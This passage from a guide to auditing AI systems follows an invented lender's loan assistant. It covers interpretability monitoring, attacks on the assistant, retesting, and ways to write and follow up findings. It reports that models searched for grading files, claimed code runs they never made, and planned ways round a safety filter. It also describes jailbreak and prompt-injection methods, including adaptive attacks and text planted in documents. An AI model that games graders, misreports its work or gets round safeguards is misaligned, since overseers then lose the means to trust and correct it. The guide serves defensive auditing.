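While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. Software flagged a conversation if a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% of a comparison set. Claude then grouped the results and removed uninteresting cases, such as fiction about a deceiver, and people reviewed the most concerning groups. In one case, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files that showed how a program would grade its work. Anthropic sometimes corrected training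 problems it found this way. It never trained the model directly on the feature readings, which might have taught the model to suppress the features without changing its behaviour.

**Confidence in test results.** Suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of tests made Anthropic less confident in its misuse results, but the experiment was incomplete. According to Mowshowitz, steering made the model write less about being tested but had much less effect on awareness it didn't express.

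In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5's internal activity marked some reckless actions as transgressive while the model was taking them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a Claude-based investigator that used a tool to translate the model's activations into sentences, then looked for places where these differed from what the model had written. In a chat where it could not run code, an early version of the model rewrote a computer game's opponent and claimed that one strategy had won "in my runs". The translated activations included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". A careful reader could have caught the false claim from the transcript alone, but the activations make it more likely that the model invented the runs than that it made an honest mistake.

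The September investigation found ten such patterns of behaviour, and Anthropic concluded that none indicated significant misalignment. In the same card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to the internal analysis.

### Objections and replies

A feature's label can be convincing but misleading. When a safety filter blocked Mythos Preview from adding a dangerous setting to a script, the model planned a workaround, and features labeled as secrecy and policy violation became active. But a tool that translates the model's activations into sentences produced text describing the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. It also warns that the tool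 can produce false details, and gives more weight to a concept that recurs across several tokens.

Model-written labels have a further weakness. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Human review helps, but only with the cases that the models pass on to human reviewers.

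Wu and Che treat every automatic label as a hypothesis to test on new examples. The lender's auditor could write 50 addresses that separate poverty from housing type, including expensive flats and cheap houses. If the "poor neighbourhood" feature is active for the expensive flats, the label is wrong. The suppression result would still be valid, but the auditor couldn't describe it as an effect of neighbourhood.

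Wu and Che's shared dictionary left 31% to 53% of the variation in activations unexplained in the models it was built from. In two models it wasn't built from, it left 59% (Mistral) and 73% (Qwen) unexplained. When they replaced Qwen's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the probability Qwen gave to the correct next token typically fell to about a third of its original value. Cyberey and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts don't correspond to a single direction, and their method would miss part of those concepts.

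The unexplained part may be unrelated to the answer under investigation. The auditor can check by rerunning the model on the applicant's file with the reconstructed activations in place of the originals. If her chance of "do not refer" stays near 60%, the dictionary probably captures most of what matters in her case. An incomplete dictionary weakens a claim that the model has no such feature more than it weakens a positive finding that survives suppression and control tests.

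**Simpler methods.** In AuditBench, the best black-box tools beat the white-box ones on average. Testing with first names revealed much of the credit bias that Cyberey and colleagues found by steering. Wu and Che compared their dictionary with two others, but did not test it against subtracting the average activations in one set of conversations from those in the other.

The argument for internal methods is that an auditor has to think of the right outside test before running it, and these methods can suggest what to test. In the credit study, steering gave the researchers a reason to look beyond the gender field. The auditor can then check such suspicions from outside. The auditor should also compare any complicated method with a simple one on the same files, and use the simple one if it does as well.

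Cyberey and colleagues published their code and used open models, so anyone with suitable computers can rerun their tests. Wu and Che plan to release their code but withhold their political prompts. Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's experiments without its model weights and internal conversations, and the company did much of the work on early versions of its models.

A vendor that won't give the lender's auditor access to the model's internals could still run the auditor's script. The auditor would choose the files, the steering strengths and the unrelated comparison features in advance, and the vendor would return every result. To help check that the vendor ran the right model, the script could include unsteered runs of the applicant's file. These should produce "do not refer" about 60% of the time, as the product did when the auditor tested it from outside.

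## Testing against attack, and retesting as attacks and versions change

The lender's auditor now knows how often the assistant misstates a loan term to ordinary borrowers, and has some idea why. These results are a poor guide to how the assistant will respond to someone who keeps trying to make it fail until they succeed. Testing against attack covers that case, but its results go out of date quickly because attackers learn new methods even when the system stays the same.

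### Who attacks, and what counts as success

An attack test needs a threat model that states who the attackers are, what access they have, how many attempts they can make and what they want. Without one, "the assistant resisted attack" could mean only that one tester tried for an afternoon without success.

Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to break its rules. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page, email, payslip or other material that the model reads while working for another person. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intentions the attacker works against. A jailbreaker works against the model's designer, usually to get content that could harm the public, while someone who plants an injection works against the user, perhaps to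 steal private data or delete files.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections need different defences. Locking an account may stop a jailbreaker, but a loan officer who opens an applicant's doctored payslip has done nothing wrong. Testers also use the terms differently. OpenAI calls a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions a "direct" prompt injection, while other testers might call it a jailbreak, so an audit report should define both terms.

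The invented lender and its auditor agree on four attackers.

| Attacker (invented case) | Access | Attempts | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with a false job history | Uploads documents that the assistant reads before drafting the note | 5 applications | Planted text makes a "refer" note more likely |
| Borrower who wants a neighbour's file | Website chat, logged in to his own account | 200 messages before the lender locks the account | Any detail from another customer's file appears |
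| Fraud ring | Many accounts and automated messages | 10,000 | Either of the above, by a method that others can reuse |
| Dishonest contractor | Can edit the policy folder | 1 document | The assistant gives borrowers false payment details |

The first two limits come from the lender's own settings, but the 10,000 is a guess about the fraud ring's patience.

To tell whether the first attacker succeeded, the auditor needs to compare results with and without the planted text, because the applicant from the earlier sections already gets "refer" in 40% of runs without it. If her original file gets "refer" in 40 of 100 runs and a doctored version gets it in 45 of 100, the difference is 5 points, give or take 14, so the planted text may have had no effect. A privacy attack is easier to judge because the auditor can search the answers for details that appear only in one invented customer's file.

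Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, and Nasr and colleagues make the same assumption. The lender's auditor should therefore show the testers the system prompt and the filter settings. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its own testers could read the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, while four outside firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. An attack found with this kind of access proves the weakness exists, but an outsider would probably need longer to find it.

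### Counting the attempts

An attack success rate of 0.5% sounds low. But if each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is 39% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 1,000. At the same success rate per attempt, the assistant might resist the applicant with five applications and almost certainly fail against the fraud ring. A client therefore can't judge the risk from the rate without the number of attempts.

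Small differences between high scores can matter a great deal over repeated attempts. In OpenAI's automated tests of prompt injection through outside material, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 98% chance against Sol.

Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from each refusal, so the hundredth attempt may be much better than the first. Attempts can also depend on the same weakness. If a filter can't read a certain file format, every attack in that format gets through, but if it can, a thousand similar attempts may all fail. Defenders also respond by locking accounts or correcting the fault. Once one person has found a method that works, others can copy it and succeed on their first attempt.

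The formula can therefore be wrong in either direction. In a test by Gray Swan, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding against Astra at least once in 15 attempts, averaged over many scenarios, compared with 27.0% against Sol. The 8.5% could mean that every attempt in every scenario has about a 0.6% chance of success, in which case the figure would reach 45% after 100 attempts. Or Astra might always fail in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the rest, and then more attempts would not raise the figure. The true result for 100 attempts is probably somewhere in between, but the 15-attempt figure alone is not enough to calculate it.

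The auditor should therefore measure how often attacks succeed at several numbers of attempts instead of extrapolating from one. For the lender, these might be 1, 5, 200 and 10,000. The auditor should report the results for each scenario as well as the average, because an average success rate of 0.5% may include one kind of document that works every time.

### Why a fixed set of attacks goes stale

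Running a few hundred known attacks against every new version mainly tests whether the developer has dealt with those attacks, though it is repeatable and takes little effort.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, attacker models that learned from their scores, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. These attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences try to stop prompt injections by making the user's real task clearer to the model. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded over 95% of the time. The human contestants also broke both.

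*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study in which adaptive attackers got past all eight prompt-injection defences it tested.

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence by itself, whereas commercial products usually combine several. They also chose the attack most likely to beat each defence and set no tight limit on computing power. Their results therefore don't show that every product fails 90% of the time, and they warn against comparing the defences with one another because the tests differed. But one successful adaptive attack is enough to show that a defence isn't robust, even if it withstood last year's attacks.

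Developers have since made considerable progress against the older attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) made hundreds of thousands of attempts to get the two models to answer 7,826 harmful requests, and had three judge models vote on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts, so an auditor who used only a fixed set of attacks would have missed them.

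A fixed set can also exaggerate an improvement. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol safely refused 5.8% of a set of high-risk biology prompts and Astra refused 97.3%. Attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so, as OpenAI acknowledges, Sol's low score was to be expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, which makes Astra's score more convincing. But the test doesn't show how Astra would do against prompts written to defeat Astra. OpenAI tested that separately, using attackers that changed their strategy in response to the model's answers.

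The lender's auditor can use the distinctions in the web-agent study to divide testers into three groups. The first group uses a fixed attack and knows nothing about the defence. The second reuses attacks that worked on a different assistant. The third, the adaptive group, gets up to ten rounds of feedback from the lender's own assistant and revises its attack after each one. If only the adaptive group succeeds, the lender has probably stopped casual attackers but not determined ones.

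### How long experts need

Another measure of a defence is how long a skilled person takes to break it. The best-known figures come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose testers look for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work across many forbidden requests.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tried. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second system's took over 7 hours and required a new attack. In an undated talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies gave times of 5 hours for breaking safeguards against biological misuse and 10 minutes for those against other harmful content.

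In the latest figure, from May 2026, Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The system and the subject both differed from those in the seven-hour test, so the shorter time doesn't mean that defences had weakened. The figures suggest that a well-defended system can now take an expert most of a working day to break, and that a less protected subject or product may take very little time.

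A lender can't judge the strength of a model's safeguards from its general ability. UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack, and found that the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their defences.

Expert time is a rough measure because it depends on who the expert is and what access they have. In one collaboration on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI's testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did, but a novice who finds a working attack online may need only minutes, as the first of the two tests suggests. Automation makes the measure even less stable. In February 2026, AISI announced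 a technique that generates universal jailbreaks automatically, even against the best-defended systems. With such a technique, the hours a person spends may matter less than the computing power available to the attacker.

The lender should compare the effort an attack takes with what the attacker gains. Seven hours of skilled work would be worthwhile for a fraud ring if it led to a £20,000 loan, and more so if the same method worked on the next fifty applications. The lender should therefore assume that someone will eventually get past the model's own defences, and limit what a successful attack can do. The restriction on the credit-file tool described earlier does this, because a borrower who jailbreaks the model still can't open his neighbour's file.

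### A procedure for retesting

An assistant needs retesting after a repair, and also when it has gone months without changes. OpenAI's tests of Astra before its release show why retesting with known attacks and variations on them isn't enough. The testers reran old jailbreaks and found no material loss of resistance. Systematic variations on established attacks produced no working exploit on the hacking benchmark they used. But a search for new methods found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added defences against them.

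The lender's auditor starts with a regression set, a collection of all past failures, including the wrong fee answers, the unwanted sales pitches, and each successful attack with a few variations. One correct answer doesn't show that a repair worked. A fault that still occurs in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 runs, but less than a 5% chance of not appearing in 60. The auditor therefore runs each case 60 times.

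Like the earlier hazard probes, each attack in the set needs a matching harmless request, such as a borrower's question about his own file. OpenAI notes that some of the high robustness scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well as attacks.

Next, the auditor runs a new set of attacks, preferably written by people who didn't write the last one. The attackers know the current defences and work within fixed limits, perhaps ten working days and 10,000 automated attempts. The auditor reports these results separately from the regression results, then adds any successful attacks to the regression set for next time.

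A higher success rate in the fresh set could mean that the assistant has become weaker or the attackers have improved. If the vendor still offers the old version, the auditor can run the new attacks on both. A success rate of 4% on each would suggest better attackers, while 4% on the new version and 1% on the old would suggest that the update weakened the assistant. The comparison favours the old version somewhat, because the testers tuned their attacks to the new one.

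The lender runs the regression set every week, commissions new attacks every three months and repeats the full audit once a year, all on the contained test copy. The dates go in the contract, because a retest left until staff have time may never happen. The law may also set dates.

Some events can't wait for the next date.

| Event (invented case) | What the auditor reruns |
|---|---|
| New model version | The full set of tests, including the 400 ordinary questions |
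| New system prompt | The regression set, the loan-terms test, and attacks on any rule that changed |
| New tool | The threat model first, then the privacy and prompt-injection tests |
| Changed filter | Attacks that it should block and harmless requests that it should let through |
| Newly published attack | The attack, adapted to this assistant, within ten working days |
| Incident | The failure itself and variations on it, which then join the regression set |

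The fifth row includes the word "adapted" because an assistant may resist the exact wording in a research paper, which its vendor has blocked, and still fail when the same idea takes a different form. The lender also needs a narrower retesting rule for routine changes to its policy documents. For example, when the lender changes the early-repayment fee, the auditor reruns the questions about that fee.

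### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose the old version of the assistant failed 2% of the time, and the auditor wants to know whether an update has doubled that to 4%. A small retest will often miss it. The usual convention is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and to want an 80% chance of detecting a change of the size that matters, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of trials for each version is then

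$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With rates of 2% and 4%, the formula gives about 1,140 trials per version. With only 400, the auditor would detect the doubling about 38% of the time. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 3% rate takes about 3,800 trials per version.

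These must be independent trials. If the answers clustered as they did in the original test, the auditor would need about 3,400 per version instead.

The auditor can use fewer trials by sending both versions the same questions and looking only at those where the results differ. About 400 shared questions would be enough in the best case, where the new version fails every question the old one failed and some others. If the two versions fail mostly different questions, sharing questions saves almost no trials.

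AISI has published a tool called optstop that keeps running trials where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This can save a lot of computing time, but the auditor has to set the stopping rule beforehand. An auditor who checks the results every 50 trials and stops as soon as they look reassuring will get reassuring results too often.

A comparison with the previous version also can't replace the pass mark. If the assistant failed 3% of the time both before and after an update, the update did no detectable harm, but the failure rate is still above the lender's 2% limit.

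### Checking that the audited model is the one in service

The lender's model runs on the vendor's computers. The vendor might replace it with a cheaper model or a compressed copy and keep the old name.

The simplest check is to compare records. The lender can store a hash of each of its own files, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone alters one character of the system prompt, the code changes, so a nightly comparison will catch an unrecorded edit. For the model, the lender has only the version name that the vendor reports with each answer. It should ask for a name that refers to one fixed version, since a name like "latest" can refer to a different model every month, but it still has to trust the vendor that the version hasn't changed.

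An outsider can also use the statistical test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which compares a service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the claimed model. The test can detect some compressed versions, but it requires that trusted copy, so it suits open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Honest vendors run the same model with different software and settings, which changes the text slightly and complicates the comparison. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for this. It calculates how likely each answer would be under the claimed model, adjusts for an overall difference in temperature, and counts the answers that still look unusual. This method also needs a trusted copy of the model. It applies the same procedure to that copy's answers under many legitimate settings to decide how many unusual answers are too many. The evaluation covered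 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest services and from seven that supplied a substitute model.

The lender rents a closed model, so its auditor has to build a baseline during the audit. The applicant's file got "do not refer" in 60% of runs. If the auditor runs the file 400 times during the audit and another 400 times three months later, a difference of more than about 7 percentage points in that rate would be unlikely to arise by chance. Such a difference would show that something had changed since the audit, but not what, or whether the new behaviour was worse.

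The same check could miss a partial substitution. If the vendor sent a tenth of the requests to a cheaper model that wrote "do not refer" in only 30% of runs, the overall share would fall from 60% to 57%, well within the margin. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could mix answers like this, or recognise test questions and treat them differently. The auditor should therefore use many prompts that look like ordinary traffic, and send them at irregular times through the same connection as borrowers' questions.

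A signed record is better evidence of which model ran than a version name. The vendor's server attaches a digital signature to a statement of which model produced an answer, with which settings and when. Anyone with the vendor's public key can confirm that the vendor issued the statement and that nobody has altered it since. But a vendor can sign a false statement. Some specialised chips can reduce this risk by measuring the software they load and signing the measurement themselves. The client then has to trust the chip's maker and know which measurement belongs to the audited model. The record still covers only what runs on the chip, so it wouldn't reveal an outdated document in the lender's policy folder.

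This lender could reasonably combine nightly hashes of its own files, a contractual duty on the vendor to announce changes, and a monthly comparison of outputs. If the vendor offers signed records, the lender should keep them, because they would be useful evidence in a dispute about what the assistant was running on a given day.

### When a finding expires

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings and the conditions under which the findings are valid, and that findings expire automatically when a key assumption stops being true. They suggest occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, along with reviews after major events and continuous automated checks for fast changes such as configuration drift.

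In the lender's report, each finding would have its own conditions. The finding on loan terms might apply to one model version, one system prompt and questions in English about personal loans, for at most twelve months. The finding on prompt injection might have the same technical conditions but last only three months, because somebody may publish a better attack even if the assistant hasn't changed. For example, a test finished in January 2026 couldn't have included the automated technique that AISI announced in February.

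Setting separate conditions for each finding keeps one change from cancelling the whole audit. If the lender replaces the repayment calculator, the privacy findings may still stand, as long as the new calculator can't reach customer files. The auditor should decide whether they do, because the engineers who made the change have a reason to call it minor. But a new model version could affect any of the assistant's behaviour, so every finding that depends on the model lapses until a retest.

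Under strict expiry, a lender that edits its system prompt every week would never have a valid audit. It might then leave known faults in place, or make small changes without recording them. One solution is to agree in advance on kinds of minor change, such as correcting a branch's opening hours, that leave the findings valid if the assistant passes the regression set. Security repairs need a separate exception that lets the lender fix a vulnerability the same day and mark the affected findings as provisional until the retest.

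Only favourable findings should expire. If the auditor found in March that a planted document could produce a "refer" note, that finding stays open, however much time passes, until someone repairs the assistant and a retest with both the old attack and new ones gives good reason to believe that the repair worked.

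## Writing findings that others can check and act on

The lender's auditor now has thousands of transcripts, and the head of lending has to decide whether to open the assistant to borrowers. Nobody at the lender will read all the transcripts, so the auditor turns them into findings. Each finding gives a conclusion about one criterion, with enough detail for a reader to check it and act on it.

The finding "The assistant sometimes gets fees wrong" would be true but useless, because an engineer wouldn't know which fees were wrong and the board wouldn't know how often the errors occurred. The auditor's finding on loan terms looks like this:

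| Part | Finding on loan terms (invented case) |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The assistant states loan terms correctly. Pass mark: upper 95% bound on wrong statements below 2% |
| Test | 80 situations, each worded five ways; two people graded all 400 answers against the policy documents in force |
| Result | Not met: 12 wrong answers (3.0%), with an interval from 1.2% to 7.5% |
| Severity | High: at the observed rate, 6,000 borrowers a month would get an answer that could cost them money or make them miss a deadline |
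| Likely cause | Seven errors: an old fee schedule in the policy folder. Three: the model left out an exception. Two: unknown |
| Confidence | High that the evidence falls short of the pass mark; moderate that the true error rate is above 2% |
| Limits | One recorded version; questions in English about personal loans; simulated borrowers |
| Recommended repair | Keep expired documents away from the model, include exceptions that affect cost, and retest with new questions |

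The 12 wrong answers are one finding because they all count towards the same pass mark. If the auditor recorded them as 12 findings, the lender could correct 11 answers, report 11 findings closed and still have an assistant that fails.

The auditor rates a finding's severity, meaning how the fault would affect people if it remained, separately from confidence in the evidence. Suppose a branch employee reports seeing a neighbour's balance in a conversation with the model that nobody saved. The evidence is weak, but the lender should still investigate the report before correcting a well-documented spelling mistake.

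The auditor tested the first cause by deleting the old fee schedule from the test copy. The assistant then answered each of the seven questions correctly in 60 runs. For the missing exception, the auditor can show that the retrieval step supplied the right passage, but not why the model didn't use part of it. In the recommendations, the auditor states what a repair has to achieve and leaves the design to the lender's engineers, because an auditor who rewrote the system prompt would later have to judge their own work.

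The limits apply to favourable findings too. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding shouldn't automatically transfer to another workflow or customer base. They also argue that the record should state which decisions people make and which they leave to the system.

### The evidence file

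The evidence file holds the records behind the findings. Brundage and colleagues want another auditor with the same access to be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions. The lender's auditor keeps:

- the versions of the model, system prompt, policy documents, tools and filters;
- every prompt, including the earlier turns of long conversations;
- the settings and random seeds;
- every output, including those from crashed and abandoned runs;
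- the rubric, both graders' marks and the third grader's decisions;
- every deviation from the plan, with its date and reason.

A random seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, so another auditor can use the same seed to redraw the same 80 situations. The seed may not reproduce the assistant's answers, because some vendors don't accept one, and even when they do, small differences between computers can change the text. The file therefore has to contain the answers themselves, from every run. Otherwise an auditor could run the test five times, keep only the best run, and leave a file with no visible fault.

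Public reports of evaluation results usually leave out details that others need to reproduce them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers 101,955 published results from 30 organisations. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported a result. In these cases, the developers' reports included none of the basic fields needed to reproduce the result, and the outside evaluators' reports included 16.6% of them on average. These figures cover only what organisations publish, so some may keep much better records privately.

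### Logs that reveal tampering

The auditor's file covers the tests, but a reader may also need to know what the lender did to the system before and after them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a fictional bank whose mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product. Investigators need to know which version was running, which prompt it used and who had approved it, but in many organisations that information is scattered across configuration files and emails.

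The paper proposes one chronological log of technical changes and human decisions, including approvals and waivers of the usual rules. Software calculates a hash for each entry from its contents and the previous entry's hash:

$$h_n = \text{SHA-256}(e_n,\ h_{n-1})$$

Here $e_n$ is the new entry, $h_{n-1}$ is the previous hash, and SHA-256 is a standard formula for calculating hashes. If somebody later alters entry 40, it will no longer match its hash, and an auditor who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. However, a person who controls the whole log could recalculate that entry's hash and every later one, or delete the last few entries. Ojewale and colleagues suggest strengthening the log with signatures or an outside timestamping service. More simply, the lender could send its auditor the latest hash every night.

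A log that no one has tampered with can still be incomplete or false. An engineer might edit the policy folder in a way that the logging software doesn't record, or a manager might log an approval for a review that never took place. A log also shows the order of events but not their causes. If complaints began the day after someone changed the system prompt, the auditor would still have to test whether the new prompt caused them.

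### From findings to an overall opinion

Financial auditors give their conclusions at one of two levels of assurance. *Reasonable assurance* means high but not absolute confidence, and the auditor states it positively: "In our opinion, the assistant meets the criterion." *Limited assurance* takes less work, and the auditor states it negatively: "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the assistant fails the criterion." A hurried reader could easily mistake the second statement for the first.

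One report can give reasonable assurance on some subjects and limited assurance on others. A large test on realistic questions might support reasonable assurance about loan terms, while two interviews and a reading of the complaints policy would support only limited assurance about how the lender handles complaints. The AI Assurance Levels described earlier measure how much access the auditor had and how far they relied on the company's word, so a report should state the AI Assurance Level as well as whether the assurance is reasonable or limited.

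The overall opinion shouldn't be an average, since ten passes don't make up for exposing customers' files. Financial auditors use four forms, which would also work here:

- An *unqualified* opinion is favourable without reservations.
- A *qualified* opinion is favourable except for a stated problem.
- An *adverse* opinion says that the problems are too serious or widespread for that.
- A *disclaimer* says that the auditor lacks the evidence to give an opinion.

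After the first test, the lender's auditor would give an adverse opinion on opening the assistant to borrowers, because stating loan terms correctly is its main job. If the only failure were a slow handover to staff at weekends, a qualified opinion would be enough.

### Safety cases

The lender can write a safety case to argue that the assistant is safe enough for a stated use, which an opinion on the criteria doesn't establish. A safety case is a structured argument that divides this main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions for each.

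The lender's main claim might be that the assistant is safe enough to answer questions about personal loans and draft notes for loan officers. This depends on at least four smaller claims:

- The assistant rarely misstates loan terms, according to the auditor's test.
- Borrowers can't open each other's files, because the credit-file tool accepts only the logged-in customer's file.
- The lender finds and compensates borrowers who receive wrong answers, according to its complaints procedure.
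- Loan officers catch bad draft notes.

The lender has no evidence for the last claim, because the scope excluded the officers' decisions. A list of passed tests would have hidden that omission. A safety case can still be one-sided, because the people who write it usually want to launch the product and may look mainly for supporting evidence. For each claim, the auditor should ask what observation would make the lender abandon it, and then look for that observation.

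OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as providing "additional evidence" for claims about capabilities and safeguards. This is sensible because even a large test can miss a rare fault. "No failure found" means only that the graders recognised no failure in these tests, on this version, with this access. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that how much an evaluation can show also depends on how powerful the model is, what people use it for and who gets access.

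A client could honestly quote "no privacy problems found" as a guarantee. The auditor can prevent this by including the numbers and stating what was not tested: "We found no disclosure of another customer's data in 1,000 simulated conversations, so a rate of up to 0.3% is still plausible. We did not test conversations in other languages."

### Corrections, redactions and disagreements

The lender's contract already lets it correct factual errors in the draft. A start-up investor argues in a Financial Express column that such corrections are not editorial control. Brundage and colleagues would also let an auditee supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions. The final record would include the auditee's responses, and an arbitrator could settle any remaining disputes.

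Suppose the lender points out that the draft gives the wrong date for the old fee schedule. The auditor checks and corrects it. The lender also argues that leaving out an exception isn't an error, because the exception affects few borrowers. The auditor disagrees, since the rubric counts any omission that would cost the borrower money as an error. The report includes the lender's objection and the result under the lender's reading. With nine errors instead of 12, the upper bound would be at least 4.2%, so the assistant would still fail.

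Redaction needs firm rules. If the auditor found words that an applicant could plant in a payslip to get a "refer" note, publishing them before the weakness is fixed would help fraudsters. The public report could disclose the weakness without quoting the words. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors also state whether any redaction is material to their conclusions. It notes that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* left out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers couldn't tell where.

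An exit clause would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the assessment's purpose and dates. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part. But readers could mistake the announcement for a good result, and the developer would have most reason to use the clause when the findings were bad.

Different readers need different amounts of detail. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, and the auditor would confirm that any summary the company published was fair. Charnock and colleagues think a summary alone gives outsiders too little evidence to judge the conclusions. They also warn that a company may press to have a near miss left out because nobody was harmed. For frontier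 developers, they recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. The lender could publish a two-page summary, provided it lists every criterion and includes the failures.

### What companies do with adverse findings

A clear report may still change nothing. In November 2026, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined public evidence of what happened after outside evaluations. It covered 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

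The study counted 211 adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), it found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. It found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

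A measure counted as a response only if it was specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed it. A developer that repaired a fault quietly, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator, would therefore count as not having responded. Companies can have decent reasons for silence, for example if describing a fix would help attackers get around it.

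Nobody outside the companies knows how common unpublished or unattributed fixes are. If 50 of the 154 findings had led to such fixes, the share without any fix would be 58% instead of 86%. Some fixes are fast. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed a gap in the monitoring of its AI agents less than 24 hours after METR found it.

A public response can also make a problem look more settled than it is. OpenAI said that it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5 and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't test that configuration properly. The Belfer Center figure is therefore good evidence that outsiders usually can't see a company's response, but much weaker evidence that companies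 usually do nothing. A repair that outsiders can't see is still a problem for a client deciding whether to rely on a model, because the client can't check it.

### Following up and closing a finding

Charnock and colleagues would have the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt, who is responsible and by when, along with its reasons for rejecting any. A named senior employee would oversee the work, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The invented lender and its auditor turn this into a procedure:

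1. Within ten working days of the final report, the lender says for each finding whether it will repair the fault, dispute the finding or accept the risk. Every repair gets a named owner and a date.
2. The lender keeps the affected function closed to borrowers until the repair passes its retest.
3. The engineers log every change under the number of the finding that prompted it, so that nobody has to guess later what the change was for.
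4. The auditor reruns the old failures, then tests the repaired version with new questions.
5. Only the auditor can close a finding. A repair that nobody independent has tested stays on the list as "repaired, unverified", and an accepted risk stays there as "accepted".
6. If a date passes or the auditor considers a response inadequate, the finding goes to the board's risk committee.

To address the finding on loan terms, the engineers delete the old fee schedule, make the retrieval step check each document's expiry date and instruct the model to include exceptions that affect cost. The auditor reruns the 12 failed questions 60 times each and finds no errors. The auditor then writes 1,000 new scenarios with one question each, to avoid the clustering that weakened the first test.

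The assistant gets 8 of the 1,000 wrong, an error rate of 0.8%. The interval runs from 0.4% to 1.6%, so the upper bound is below 2%. The assistant also answers 93% of the questions that the policy documents cover, so it didn't improve merely by refusing to answer. The auditor closes the finding for this version.

At that rate, about 1,600 borrowers a month would still get a wrong answer. The auditor adds the eight new failures to the regression set, and the lender puts a link beside every quoted fee so borrowers can check the current schedule.

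## How clients use audit evidence

The repaired assistant now meets the pass mark for loan terms, but the invented lender has rented the model only on a trial contract. Before signing a two-year contract, the lender asks the vendor for evidence that the model is sound. The vendor sends a system card, an outside evaluator's report, two certificates and a report on its security controls. These documents may all be accurate, but none covers early-repayment fees.

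### Who examined what

The main documents a buyer is likely to see differ most in whether anyone tested the outputs.

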